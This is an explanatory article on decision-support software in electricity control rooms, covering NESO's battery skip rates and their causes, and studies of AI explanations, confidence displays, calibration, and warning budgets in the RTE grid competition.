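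By July 2026 the improvement had disappeared, and the technology-specific rate for bids and offers together was about 44 per cent, the same as in July 2025. Yet operators were using 2.7 times as much cheap battery energy. In July 2025 they skipped 61 of the 138 gigawatt-hours in merit and used 77. A year later they skipped 166 of 374 and used 208. If the rate measured distrust, it would imply that operators trusted batteries no more than before, despite this increase.

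The market analysis company Modo Energy reaches a gloomier conclusion in *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026). It found that batteries offered more than twice as much volume between June and August as in the previous summer, while NESO took almost exactly the same amount. Both accounts can be true, because Modo compared offers, whereas bids made up 263 of the 374 gigawatt-hours in merit in July.

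### What skips cost, and what avoiding them can cost

NESO estimates that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5 per cent of what it spent on energy balancing in the Balancing Mechanism. The estimate is the price of the actions operators accepted minus the price of the cheapest available set. It uses stage 6, whereas the target uses stage 5.

The true figure is probably lower. The calculation assumes perfect hindsight and treats each five-minute period as independent, so a battery can in effect sell the same stored energy twice. When NESO limited each battery to one full charge and discharge a day, the estimate fell by about a quarter. The consultancy LCP Delta checked the work and agreed that it probably overstates the cost.

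Following strict price order can also be expensive. Suppose a battery's owner in Scotland plans to discharge it on a windy day, when the lines to England are already full. An operator pays the owner to hold back. The battery still has its energy, so the owner schedules it to discharge later, and the operator has to pay again. NESO calls this repetitive re-trading and estimates that it added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. Even the lower figure is well above the roughly £35 million that skips cost that year.

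Some operators therefore skip such batteries to save money. Others evidently don't, since NESO lists inconsistent control-room decisions as one of the problems. It has shortlisted a rule under which operators would turn to generation before storage behind these constraints. Departing from price order would then be official policy, and an operator who strictly followed prices would be breaking the rule.

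### The search for causes

NESO and its consultants spent months trying to explain the skips. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, the summary of this root cause analysis, covers 25 hypotheses, whose evaluation ended in April 2026. The ratings that bear most on operators and their tools are:

| Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Zonal allocation: operators accept dearer volume in one zone while skipping cheaper volume in another | Strong |
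| Contracts for quick, slow and balancing reserve | Strong |
| Mandatory frequency response | Strong |
| SORT's dispatch advice | Moderate |
| The Open Balancing Platform | Moderate |
| Keeping spare capacity before the evening peak | Moderate |
| Lost data links between units and the control room | Moderate |
| Individual operators' decisions | Weak |
| Difficult system conditions | Weak |

The standard for a "strong" cause is modest. A cause qualifies if it changes the skip rate by more than 2 per cent, affects more than 5 per cent of the volume skipped or accepted out of price order, or has a correlation above 0.7. The corresponding limits for "weak" are 0.5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.3. Where the criteria gave different ratings, the analysts used their judgement.

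Several of the larger effects on the skip rate have little to do with what operators think of the software. NESO pays the owners of reserve units to keep capacity free for emergencies, so an operator who leaves that capacity alone is using it as intended. NESO plans to exclude units with quick or slow reserve contracts from the skip count, which should lower the published rate without any change in the control room. The moderate rating for SORT's advice implies that some skips happen because operators follow that advice.

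Zonal allocation is harder to interpret. NESO groups it with operational discretion, which suggests that operators have some say in how much each zone supplies. But NESO plans to monitor the effect as it upgrades the software, so it seems to attribute much of the problem to the zones themselves.

The weak rating for individual decisions does not show that operators trust their tools. NESO compared anonymised operators and found a weak relationship between skips and total experience. The relationship was moderate for people with few shifts in the dataset, but their results are the most affected by chance. Comparing operators also can't reveal a habit they all share, such as rejecting the same tenth of the good recommendations.

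The analysis has wider limits, several of which NESO acknowledges. Relationships were often non-linear, intermittent or contradictory, and an attempt to model many causes together was inconclusive. The team compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models, enough that some patterns will appear by chance. Between January and April, the rating for actions to create reserve fell from moderate to weak when closer modelling suggested that the first correlation was spurious, and the rating for buying energy to replace curtailed wind power rose from weak to moderate.

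More seriously, the analysts had to infer operators' reasons from the results. A related NESO research project, described by the Energy Networks Association, set out to remedy a lack of "centralised clarity in dispatch reasoning". Its approach is to train models to predict instructions and then examine which factors drive the predictions. According to the project description, more direct methods are impractical because operators issue so many instructions. The project also defines a decision as issuing an instruction, so an operator who reads a recommendation and does nothing is not counted as making a decision, even though inaction is one of the simplest ways to reject advice.

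### The records that would reveal aversion

To identify algorithm aversion, NESO would need four linked records for each decision.

The *advice shown* is what was on the operator's screen at the time, including which tool produced it and whether the operator opened it. Rerunning the software later isn't enough, because corrected data or a software update may change the output.

The *action taken* has to include partial acceptance, delay and doing nothing. Together with the advice, it separates rejections from skips.

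An operator's stated reason shows whether they doubt the tool, are protecting reserve or know that a unit has a fault. Operators can't write an explanation for every action. Dyke reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that they took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, which is about 280 an hour. They could choose a reason from a short list when they reject an expensive or safety-critical recommendation, and for a random sample of the rest. A reason given on the spot may still be an excuse, so someone should check it against the data.

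Judging the *outcome* requires replaying both the recommendation and the operator's choice to see how each affects cost and security over several hours. The replay should also separate what the operator could have known at the time from what emerged later. Otherwise, a sensible decision can look like aversion to the advice because the wind changed.

In January, NESO told the industry that its plans for the control room include systems to log key decisions, actions and "their rationale". NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026) discloses that whistleblowers made allegations about operational decision-making and record-keeping, and that Eversheds Sutherland is conducting an independent investigation.

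With all four records, the two-battery case is much easier to judge. Suppose the log shows that the software recommended A, but the operator instructed B and gave "A nearly empty" as her reason. If A's data at the time showed little energy left, her decision was reasonable. If the screen showed a full battery and the replay confirms that A would have been cheaper and just as safe, she rejected good advice. One such case can't establish whether she distrusts the software or misread the screen. A pattern of similar rejections after a visible failure of the tool would suggest aversion.

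## Showing the reasons for a recommendation

The software can give reasons for a recommendation in a part of the screen called the *rationale display*. Good reasons might persuade a doubtful operator to accept a sound plan, and weak ones might make a trusting operator more cautious. Whether they do depends largely on what the display contains.

None of the experiments described below involved grid operators. Most participants were online workers, though one study tested hospital staff and another observed rail signallers.

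### A display for one overloaded line

Suppose lines 1 and 2 carry power from the hills to a harbour town. At two in the afternoon the software recommends that Hill power station produce 40 megawatts less and Harbour power station 40 more. A useful display might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the display | Content |
|---|---|
| Limit at risk | If line 2 fails, line 1 would carry 112 MW. Its limit is 100 MW. |
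| Effect of each megawatt | Moving 1 MW from Hill to Harbour takes 0.4 MW off line 1. |
| After the action | 112 − 40 × 0.4 = 96 MW |
| Data | Meters at Hill, Harbour and in the town, 13:59. Meadow solar park: 30 MW, last reading 11:40. |
| The plan fails if | Meadow produces more than 38 MW. |
| Not in the model | Voltage limits, maintenance crews |

Moving a megawatt reduces the flow on line 1 by less than a megawatt because some of the power flows along other paths. Engineers use the grid model to calculate the share that comes off line 1, which they call a distribution factor.

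The operator can use this factor to check the plan in her head. The flow on line 1 has to fall by 12 megawatts, so the smallest sufficient move is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 megawatts, and the other 10 add a margin of 4 megawatts on the line. She can also see why the software didn't choose a cheaper power station. If each megawatt moved from that station took only 0.1 off line 1, the station would have to cut its output by 120 megawatts to get the same 12-megawatt reduction.

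Plans to open or close a coupler need a different display, because switching changes the paths power takes and therefore the factors. The operator needs to see the flow before and after switching on the lines where it changes most, and the single fault that would do the most harm afterwards.

Operators also need to know about settings that shape the advice. The software that Fuxjäger and colleagues tested has a setting for how strongly to favour switching operations over redispatch. Raising it from zero to three quarters of its maximum cut redispatch by about 97 per cent but required many more switching operations. An operator who finds an unusual amount of switching in a plan should be able to see that someone set the software to favour it.

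### When one reading is out of date

The data link to the Meadow solar park failed at 11:40, when the sky was cloudy and the park was producing 30 megawatts. The sky has since cleared, and Meadow now produces 60. Each extra megawatt from Meadow adds 0.5 to the flow that line 1 would carry if line 2 failed, so the model's figures for that flow are 15 megawatts too low.

| Flow on line 1 if line 2 fails | In the model | On the real grid |
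|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 112 MW | 127 MW |
| After the action | 96 MW | 111 MW |

The plan would therefore leave line 1 exposed to an overload. The operator would have to move about 68 megawatts instead of 40 to bring the line down to its limit.

If the display showed only "relieves line 1", the operator would see nothing wrong. The time of the last reading shows that Meadow's figure is more than two hours old. A stale reading from a distant plant could be harmless, but the failure condition shows that this one matters. The plan leaves 4 megawatts to spare on line 1, and 8 more megawatts from Meadow would use that up. On a sunny afternoon the operator has good reason to suspect that Meadow is producing more than 38 megawatts, and she can phone its owner to find out.

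The display can't reveal every bad input. If a faulty device keeps sending the old value with a new timestamp, the reading will look fresh. The developers can also list only the omissions they know about, and operators may stop reading that list if it never changes.

### Charts and fluent text

Many AI tools explain their output with a feature-importance chart, which scores how much each input influenced the result. For the plan above, the chart might give Hill's output 35 per cent, the town's demand 30 and Meadow 5. Even if these scores are accurate, the operator can't tell from them whether line 1 will stay below 100 megawatts. Meadow's low score could also mislead her, because some methods score an input by how far it is from its usual value. A stale reading that looks normal may therefore get a low score even though the plan depends on it.

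*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concedes that such explanations sometimes expose a gross error, as when software diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But an explanation can also falsely reassure people when the software is wrong for reasons that look sensible, and it may lead them to reject a correct answer when the reasons look odd.

An operator learns about the software from a chart of this kind, but she learns about the grid from the flows and limits. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes remedies for over-reliance that help people understand an AI system from those that encourage them to consider the evidence themselves.

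A language model might write that reducing output at Hill "eases pressure on line 1 while Harbour supports local demand". This reads well but gives the operator nothing to check. If an optimiser made the plan and the language model only describes it, the stated reasons may be guesses. A language model that makes a recommendation itself may also give reasons afterwards that don't match how it reached the answer. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish stories that only rationalise an outcome from explanations that offer testable evidence. Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely too heavily on a system and gradually lose their expertise.

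Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately describes how the software reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the person check the answer. A neural network might have produced the Hill plan without using the factor of 0.4, but the factor still shows whether the plan would work. Faithful explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults in the software.

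### Better decisions or more acceptance

In many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues therefore tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

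On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People with the AI were right 89 per cent of the time without explanations and 88 per cent when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer. On the book reviews and logic questions, people with the AI also beat both people alone and the AI alone, and explanations again did not improve accuracy significantly. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. They made people more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

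Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations did help. Across five studies, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

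In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes (50 rows by 50 columns), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. A list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, although it described the same route. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

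More recent experiments with prose explanations have produced results closer to Bansal's. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model did not meaningfully improve accuracy. They increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People also took longer to decide, and their response times varied more, which would be a serious drawback for an operator with only minutes to act.

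Showing the parts of a recommendation separately can have the same effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. Those who saw the separate verdicts followed right advice more often (74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent, compared with 41.9). The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement made people more likely to follow the advice even though the advice was no more likely to be right.

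Citing sources may work better than giving explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations could increase reliance on a language model, while sources helped people reject its wrong answers. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Assistants such as the California ISO's Genie, which cites the documents it uses, may therefore help operators catch errors if they open those documents, though not all operators will. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that those who reported relying more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who reported relying less made more use of the underlying evidence.

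### Specialists who plan and supervise

Planning hospital shifts resembles dispatch in some ways, because the planner must meet forecast demand with limited resources and many rules. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their jobs. The tool proposed six changes to a plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing".

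The reasons hardly affected acceptance. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 changes without reasons and 4.50 with them, and their confidence in their decisions was practically the same. But eye-tracking glasses showed that the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71 per cent without reasons to 64 per cent with them, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19 to 24 per cent.

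Some of this shift is unavoidable because reading the added text takes time. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons also reduced the need to check the plan by eye. This could be efficient if the advice is right, but an operator who reads "relieves line 1" and then looks less at the flows is more likely to miss a stale reading. The study didn't measure whether participants accepted the right changes, so it can't show whether the reasons made their decisions better or worse.

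Reasons may matter more for trust among people who supervise a system for years. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (*Understanding Is Key*, 2018) observed experienced rail signallers for 90 minutes each in four British control centres and asked them to rate the software that sets routes for trains. Understanding of the software was the strongest factor in the signallers' trust, whereas laboratory studies had usually found that trust depends most on a system's reliability and competence.

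The signalling software doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience and decide when to step in. They rarely switch the software off, but often overrule it briefly. Displaying the next route and the reason for it might prevent some needless interventions. But the study didn't test this, and a link between understanding and trust doesn't show that more information would improve decisions.

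Balfe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people kept trusting and using an automated system if they knew why it might err. That is a good reason to tell operators what a model leaves out.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that these results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the AI's answer easy to verify. For example, finding the way out of a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall. When the AI searches and the person checks, together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

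They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, including two of Bansal's tasks, the combination did beat both, but it did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

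This table is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld knew the results when they made the classifications, some of which are debatable. Both also worked on Bansal's study, so they were partly explaining their own findings.

The maze studies are a better test because they varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace them step by step, and the benefit disappeared. Explanations also didn't help in small mazes, where the exit was already easy to find. The theory fits the used-car experiment too, since an argument for a price doesn't let a layperson verify the price. It also fits the review experiment, since a few highlighted words don't show whether a mixed review is positive overall. The theory could also explain why explanations brought no significant benefit on average in the experiments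 that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

An operator may be able to check only part of a recommendation. The display for line 1 lets the operator verify that the plan relieves the line if the inputs are right, but not that it is the cheapest plan. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They expect that showing people a route to one exit would hardly help, because they would need the shortest route to each exit to compare them.

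A larger problem with applying the maze result to control rooms is that operators see a model of the grid rather than the grid itself. The participants could see the real maze, and every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules. If Meadow's reading is stale, the reasons for a wrong recommendation can look sound on the operator's screen, because the model lacks the information that would reveal the error.

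### Running the plan through a simulator

Most plans are more complex than the one for line 1, so operators need a computer to check them. A power-flow simulator calculates the flow on every line from the power entering and leaving the grid at each substation, the properties of the lines and the positions of the switches. To check a plan, it applies the proposed action and then runs a contingency analysis.

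As in the maze, checking a plan takes far less work than searching for one. The Dutch example had 512 possible versions of the grid. If the switches stay in the same positions all day, checking one plan at 24 hourly steps, with the grid intact and with each of 50 possible faults, takes 24 × 51 = 1,224 calculations. Checking all 512 versions would take about 627,000.

The simulator is most useful when it works differently from the tool that made the plan. Many optimisers use simplified equations that ignore voltage, so a full simulation can show that a plan would push the voltage too low. It can also show that a plan doesn't clear an overload when a language model's output states that it does.

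Some tools already choose plans with a simulator. The software that Fuxjäger and colleagues tested simulates switching and redispatch on a forecast and picks whichever lowers the highest line load more. Running its choice through the same simulator with the same forecast would mostly repeat the calculation. Testing the choice with more and less wind than forecast would be more informative, because the researchers found that a few switching plans fail badly when the wind differs from the forecast. They were considering adding such a check to their assistant.

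| Error | Revealed by a full simulation with the same data? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser ignored voltage | Yes | – |
| The wind forecast is too low | No | Simulations with more wind |
| Meadow's reading is two hours old | No | A call to Meadow's owner |
| Someone entered the wrong limit for line 1 | No | Equipment records |
| A crew is working at Harbour | No | The maintenance log |

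For the Hill plan, a simulator that uses Meadow's old reading will also put line 1 at 96 megawatts. The operator then has two results that agree, and the used-car experiment suggests that she may find this convincing. A good display would show that both results depend on the same 11:40 reading. Otherwise the check could make her more confident in a bad plan.

A meter on line 1 offers better evidence because it doesn't depend on the reading from Meadow. Suppose the software calculates that line 1 is carrying 74 megawatts. Both lines are in service, so each extra megawatt from Meadow adds 0.3 megawatts to line 1, and the real flow is 74 + 30 × 0.3 = 83 megawatts. If the display shows the calculated and measured flows side by side, the operator can see that the model is wrong before she acts on the plan. She would still have to find out which input is wrong, and the two-hour-old reading from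 Meadow is the obvious place to start.

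## Showing how sure the system is

The display for the Hill plan shows that the plan fails if Meadow solar park produces more than 38 megawatts, but not how likely that is. The software could estimate the odds by simulating the afternoon under 1,000 possible cloud patterns. If Meadow stayed at or below 38 megawatts in 850 of them, a *confidence indicator* beside the plan could show 85 per cent.

That figure would be badly wrong that afternoon, because every simulation would start from the old reading of 30 megawatts while Meadow is already producing 60. A confidence figure usually depends on the same data and model as the recommendation, so the operator needs some independent reason to believe it.

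The experiments on confidence displays described below tested pilots, online workers and students. The grid studies are simulations in which no operators took part.

### Checking the figure against the record

A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the recommendations turn out to be right. Of all the recommendations marked 90 per cent, nine in ten should prove right. One plan can't show whether the figure is calibrated, but a batch of replayed plans can. Suppose the tool that was right about 90 of 100 plans had marked them like this:

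| Confidence shown | Plans | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The figures in the first two rows are about right, and the tool looks overconfident in the third. The average gap, weighted by the number of plans, is called the expected calibration error, and here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points. But the third row may be bad luck, since even a perfectly calibrated tool would get six or more of 20 such plans wrong about one time in five.

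The *Brier score* summarises the whole record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each plan, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the plan was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right plan marked 99 per cent adds (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.99² = 0.98. The squares in the three rows total 0.985, 2.70 and 4.40, so the score is 8.085 ÷ 100 = 0.081.

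A tool that showed 90 per cent for every plan would be perfectly calibrated on this record, but it would not help the operator decide which plans to check. Its Brier score would be 0.090. The first tool scores slightly better, despite its overconfidence, because it gives lower figures to the riskier plans.

Developers often have to correct a machine-learning system's raw scores before anyone can read them as probabilities. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), an image-recognition network gave scores too close to 0 and 1, and a formula fitted to known outcomes made them less extreme.

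### What counts as right

All this assumes that someone can sort plans into right and wrong, although several plans may solve the same problem. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) offers a workable method. It compares a learned controller with a reference solution and counts the controller's performance as unacceptable if its cost or violations of grid limits exceed the reference solution's by more than a set tolerance.

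The Hill plan could count as "right" if, in a replay with the measured flows, it keeps every line within its limit after any single fault, and if it cost at most £1,000 more than the cheapest safe plan the operator could have found at the time. Almost every plan would look wrong if its cost were compared with that of a plan made in perfect hindsight.

The two conditions can give very different percentages. For example, 98 per cent of such plans might be safe, but only 75 per cent both safe and cheap. An operator who sees "75 per cent confidence" may then reject a plan that is almost certainly safe and at worst a little expensive. The display could instead show "98 per cent likely to keep line 1 within its limit until 15:00", which is longer but much harder to misread.

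### Five ways to show it

| Form | What the operator might see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 85% likely to keep line 1 within its limit |
| Band | Medium confidence (70 to 90%) |
| Set of plausible actions | Move 40 MW, move 70 MW, or open the coupler at Harbour |
| Graded alarm | Amber: check solar output before acting |
| Abstention | No recommendation: solar reading out of date |

A percentage gives the most information, but it can suggest more precision than a record of 100 plans supports. Bands avoid this, but they can put 89 and 91 per cent in different categories and 71 and 89 per cent in the same one.

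The length of a list of suggested actions reflects the system's uncertainty only if the list grows when the system is less sure. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes software that narrows a huge number of switching actions to a few feasible ones with risk scores. This software could supply such a list, but if it always suggested five actions, operators could not use the list's length to judge how sure it was.

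With percentages and bands, the operator has to notice a low value herself, whereas an alarm interrupts her. If the system abstains, she can't follow a doubtful plan, but she has to solve the problem herself, perhaps with little time. Some designers also want to show confidence cues only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting, a guideline cited in slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association.

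### Pilots in icy conditions

The most encouraging experiment is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half the pilots learned only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its current confidence, updated continually, and a trend line showing how it had changed.

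Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The pilots were specialists doing a realistic task, and the researchers measured their actions as well as their beliefs. But a pilot soon finds out whether a response to icing is working, while a grid operator who prepares for a fault that never happens gets no such feedback.

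An earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, shows why people need to know when an aid may be wrong. Accurate information helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The harm was particularly large when the display, like a dispatch recommendation to a grid operator, told pilots what to do instead of reporting the state of the aircraft.

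Pilots may not want to weigh probabilities in the cockpit. *Resilience Through Appropriation* reports interviews with professional pilots about a tool for choosing an alternative airport. The pilots would not have trusted the tool blindly, but they rejected the idea of deliberately working out how much to trust it while making a decision. If grid operators feel the same way, they will need to learn a tool's weaknesses beforehand.

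### Following the figure without deciding better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people can use a confidence figure sensibly and still gain nothing from it. They asked 72 online workers to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 people, each time giving an answer, seeing information from a model and then choosing between their own answer and the model's. Some participants were also told how many times out of 10 the model was right on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

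Participants who saw the model's confidence figures chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. Those who didn't see them relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The display changed how people relied on the model, as its designers wanted, but it didn't make their final answers more accurate.

The cases in which the model had low confidence were also hard for people. Participants averaged 65 per cent accuracy on their own and the model 75 per cent, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Participants did no better when the model's low confidence led them back to their own answer, and they mostly agreed with the model already when its confidence was high. Some participants knew the person's marital status, an important fact that their model lacked, but this made no significant difference.

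A low confidence figure therefore helps an operator only if she has a better option, such as phoning Meadow's owner or choosing a plan with more margin. This may also be why displaying confidence brought no significant benefit on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

### Probabilities from language models

In newer experiments, the figures themselves may also be poor. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 100 university students solved visual puzzles and 80 answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was right 60 per cent of the time.

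On the puzzles, students who saw a specialised network's probability for every possible answer got 60.5 per cent right. This was the highest average, but groups with other kinds of AI help did not score significantly lower. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 supplied the probabilities and often rated wrong answers as very likely. Students who saw its probabilities scored 47.0 per cent, and those who saw only its answer scored 48.5 per cent.

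Students who read the model's written argument scored 72.5 per cent, well above the model alone. Most earlier experiments found much weaker results for prose explanations. A reader can check an argument about a logic question step by step, which a bare "97 per cent" doesn't allow. With only 20 students per group and ten questions each, the result needs repeating.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been under a rule that accepted the network's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, 9 points higher than the same students achieved by weighing the probabilities themselves. They applied the rule after the fact and did not test it on a new group.

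Users can also ask a language model for a confidence figure, but the figure may not match the model's error rate. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a method that kept confidence well calibrated when researchers tuned a small language model on one set of questions and tested it on three others. A system operator would still have to test the figures on its own maintenance requests or switching plans before displaying them.

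### A competition with a limited supply of warnings

Since 2019 the French system operator RTE has held competitions in which researchers write programs, called agents, that run a simulated grid (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In the 2021 competition the agents also had to warn an imaginary operator when they were unlikely to cope. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and the results.

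The agents ran part of a standard test grid in five-minute steps through 24 separate weeks. They could switch lines, rearrange substations and change the output of power stations. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. If any customers lost supply, the week ended in failure.

An agent could send a warning at any step, naming one of three areas of the grid. Each warning used one point of an *attention budget*, which held at most three points and regained 1.5 points a day. An agent that sent three warnings in a row had to wait about 16 hours to send another.

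A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. With less than 10 minutes, the operator would have too little time to study the problem, and the designers considered warnings more than 60 minutes ahead not selective enough. An agent earned 100 points for a week without failure. If a failure followed a useful warning, the agent earned up to 100 points, depending on the timing, and lost a third of that for naming the wrong area. It lost 200 points for a failure without a useful warning. These points made up 30 per cent of the total score, and the rest depended on how cheaply and reliably the agent ran the grid.

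About 100 people took part. The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a useful warning in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four of its eight. Only one of these nine warnings earned full marks.

The winner looked for a sequence of up to four actions that would clear an overload and sent a warning only if it found none. It averaged 0.63 warnings a day, compared with 0.78 for the runner-up, and had too little budget for a warning 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent. In one January week the runner-up sent its last warning 75 minutes before the failure, which was too early to count, and had no budget left to send another. In several other weeks an agent's last warning came just ten minutes before the end, often right after the opponent had disconnected an important line.

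Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sends a warning whenever one line is out of service and another is overloaded. Paired with a program that never took action, the rule gave useful warnings in 14 of 24 month-long runs. Paired with a program that searched for remedies, it did so in only 10, because it used up its allowance of warnings on overloads, many of which the program fixed. Simulating the next possible line failure raised the figures to 21 and 13. These results suggest that signs of stress on the grid are a poor substitute for an estimate of whether the software can handle that stress.

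The attention budget is a reasonable way to make developers limit warnings, but nobody measured it on people. The designers chose how much attention each warning uses, how quickly the budget recovers, and the 35-minute figure. A real operator may need three warnings in one stormy afternoon, and the competition could not show whether she would have used any of them to prevent a failure.

### Why most warnings are false

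Most low-confidence warnings are false when nearly all the advice is right, just as most overload warnings are false when overloads are rare. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and its low-confidence warnings flag 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. The tool then flags 18 wrong recommendations and 98 good ones, so 98 of its 116 warnings are false.

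| | Wrong plans | Good plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No warning | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 warnings (about 16 per cent) are true, so the operator may stop checking them, a response known as the cry-wolf effect.

The warning is still useful. The chance that a plan is wrong is 2 per cent overall, 16 per cent with a warning and 0.2 per cent without one. With the invented figures used earlier (£500 for a check that catches 80 per cent of errors, and £200,000 for a wrong plan), checking a flagged plan prevents an expected loss of about £24,800. Checking an unflagged one prevents about £360, which is less than the check costs. So the operator should check the flagged plans and accept the others unless they could cause a blackout. It would help if the display showed her that about one warning in six is true, so that she doesn't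 mistake a run of false ones for a fault.

At 100 recommendations a day, this tool would produce nearly 12 warnings a day, far more than the 1.5 that the competition's budget allows. A stricter setting might catch only half of the wrong plans but flag just 0.5 per cent of the good ones. Over ten days it would produce about 15 warnings, which fits the budget, and two thirds of them would be correct. But it would miss ten wrong plans in that time instead of two. In signal detection theory, this change moves the threshold but does not necessarily improve sensitivity.

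### Unfamiliar grid states

The calculation depends on the warning catching 90 per cent of errors, a rate that developers can measure only on past cases. The rate may be far lower when the grid is in a state not found in those cases, for example with two major lines out of service and record solar output. The software will still produce a percentage, because its formula gives one for any input, but that percentage will not be based on similar cases.

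Engineers distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, the ordinary randomness of wind and demand, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the current situation. A tool with years of data on gusty days can be well calibrated about gusts, but those data are little help with a grid layout that nobody has used before.

Corrections that work on familiar data may not work on new data. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a standard correction fitted on clear satellite images barely changed the calibration error on cloudy ones, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. That is a gap of about 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Combining several models helped only partly. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) analyses the kind of network that some grid projects use, and explains that a correction fitted beforehand becomes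 wrong when conditions change. Developers can't refit it then because they don't yet know which of the new answers are right.

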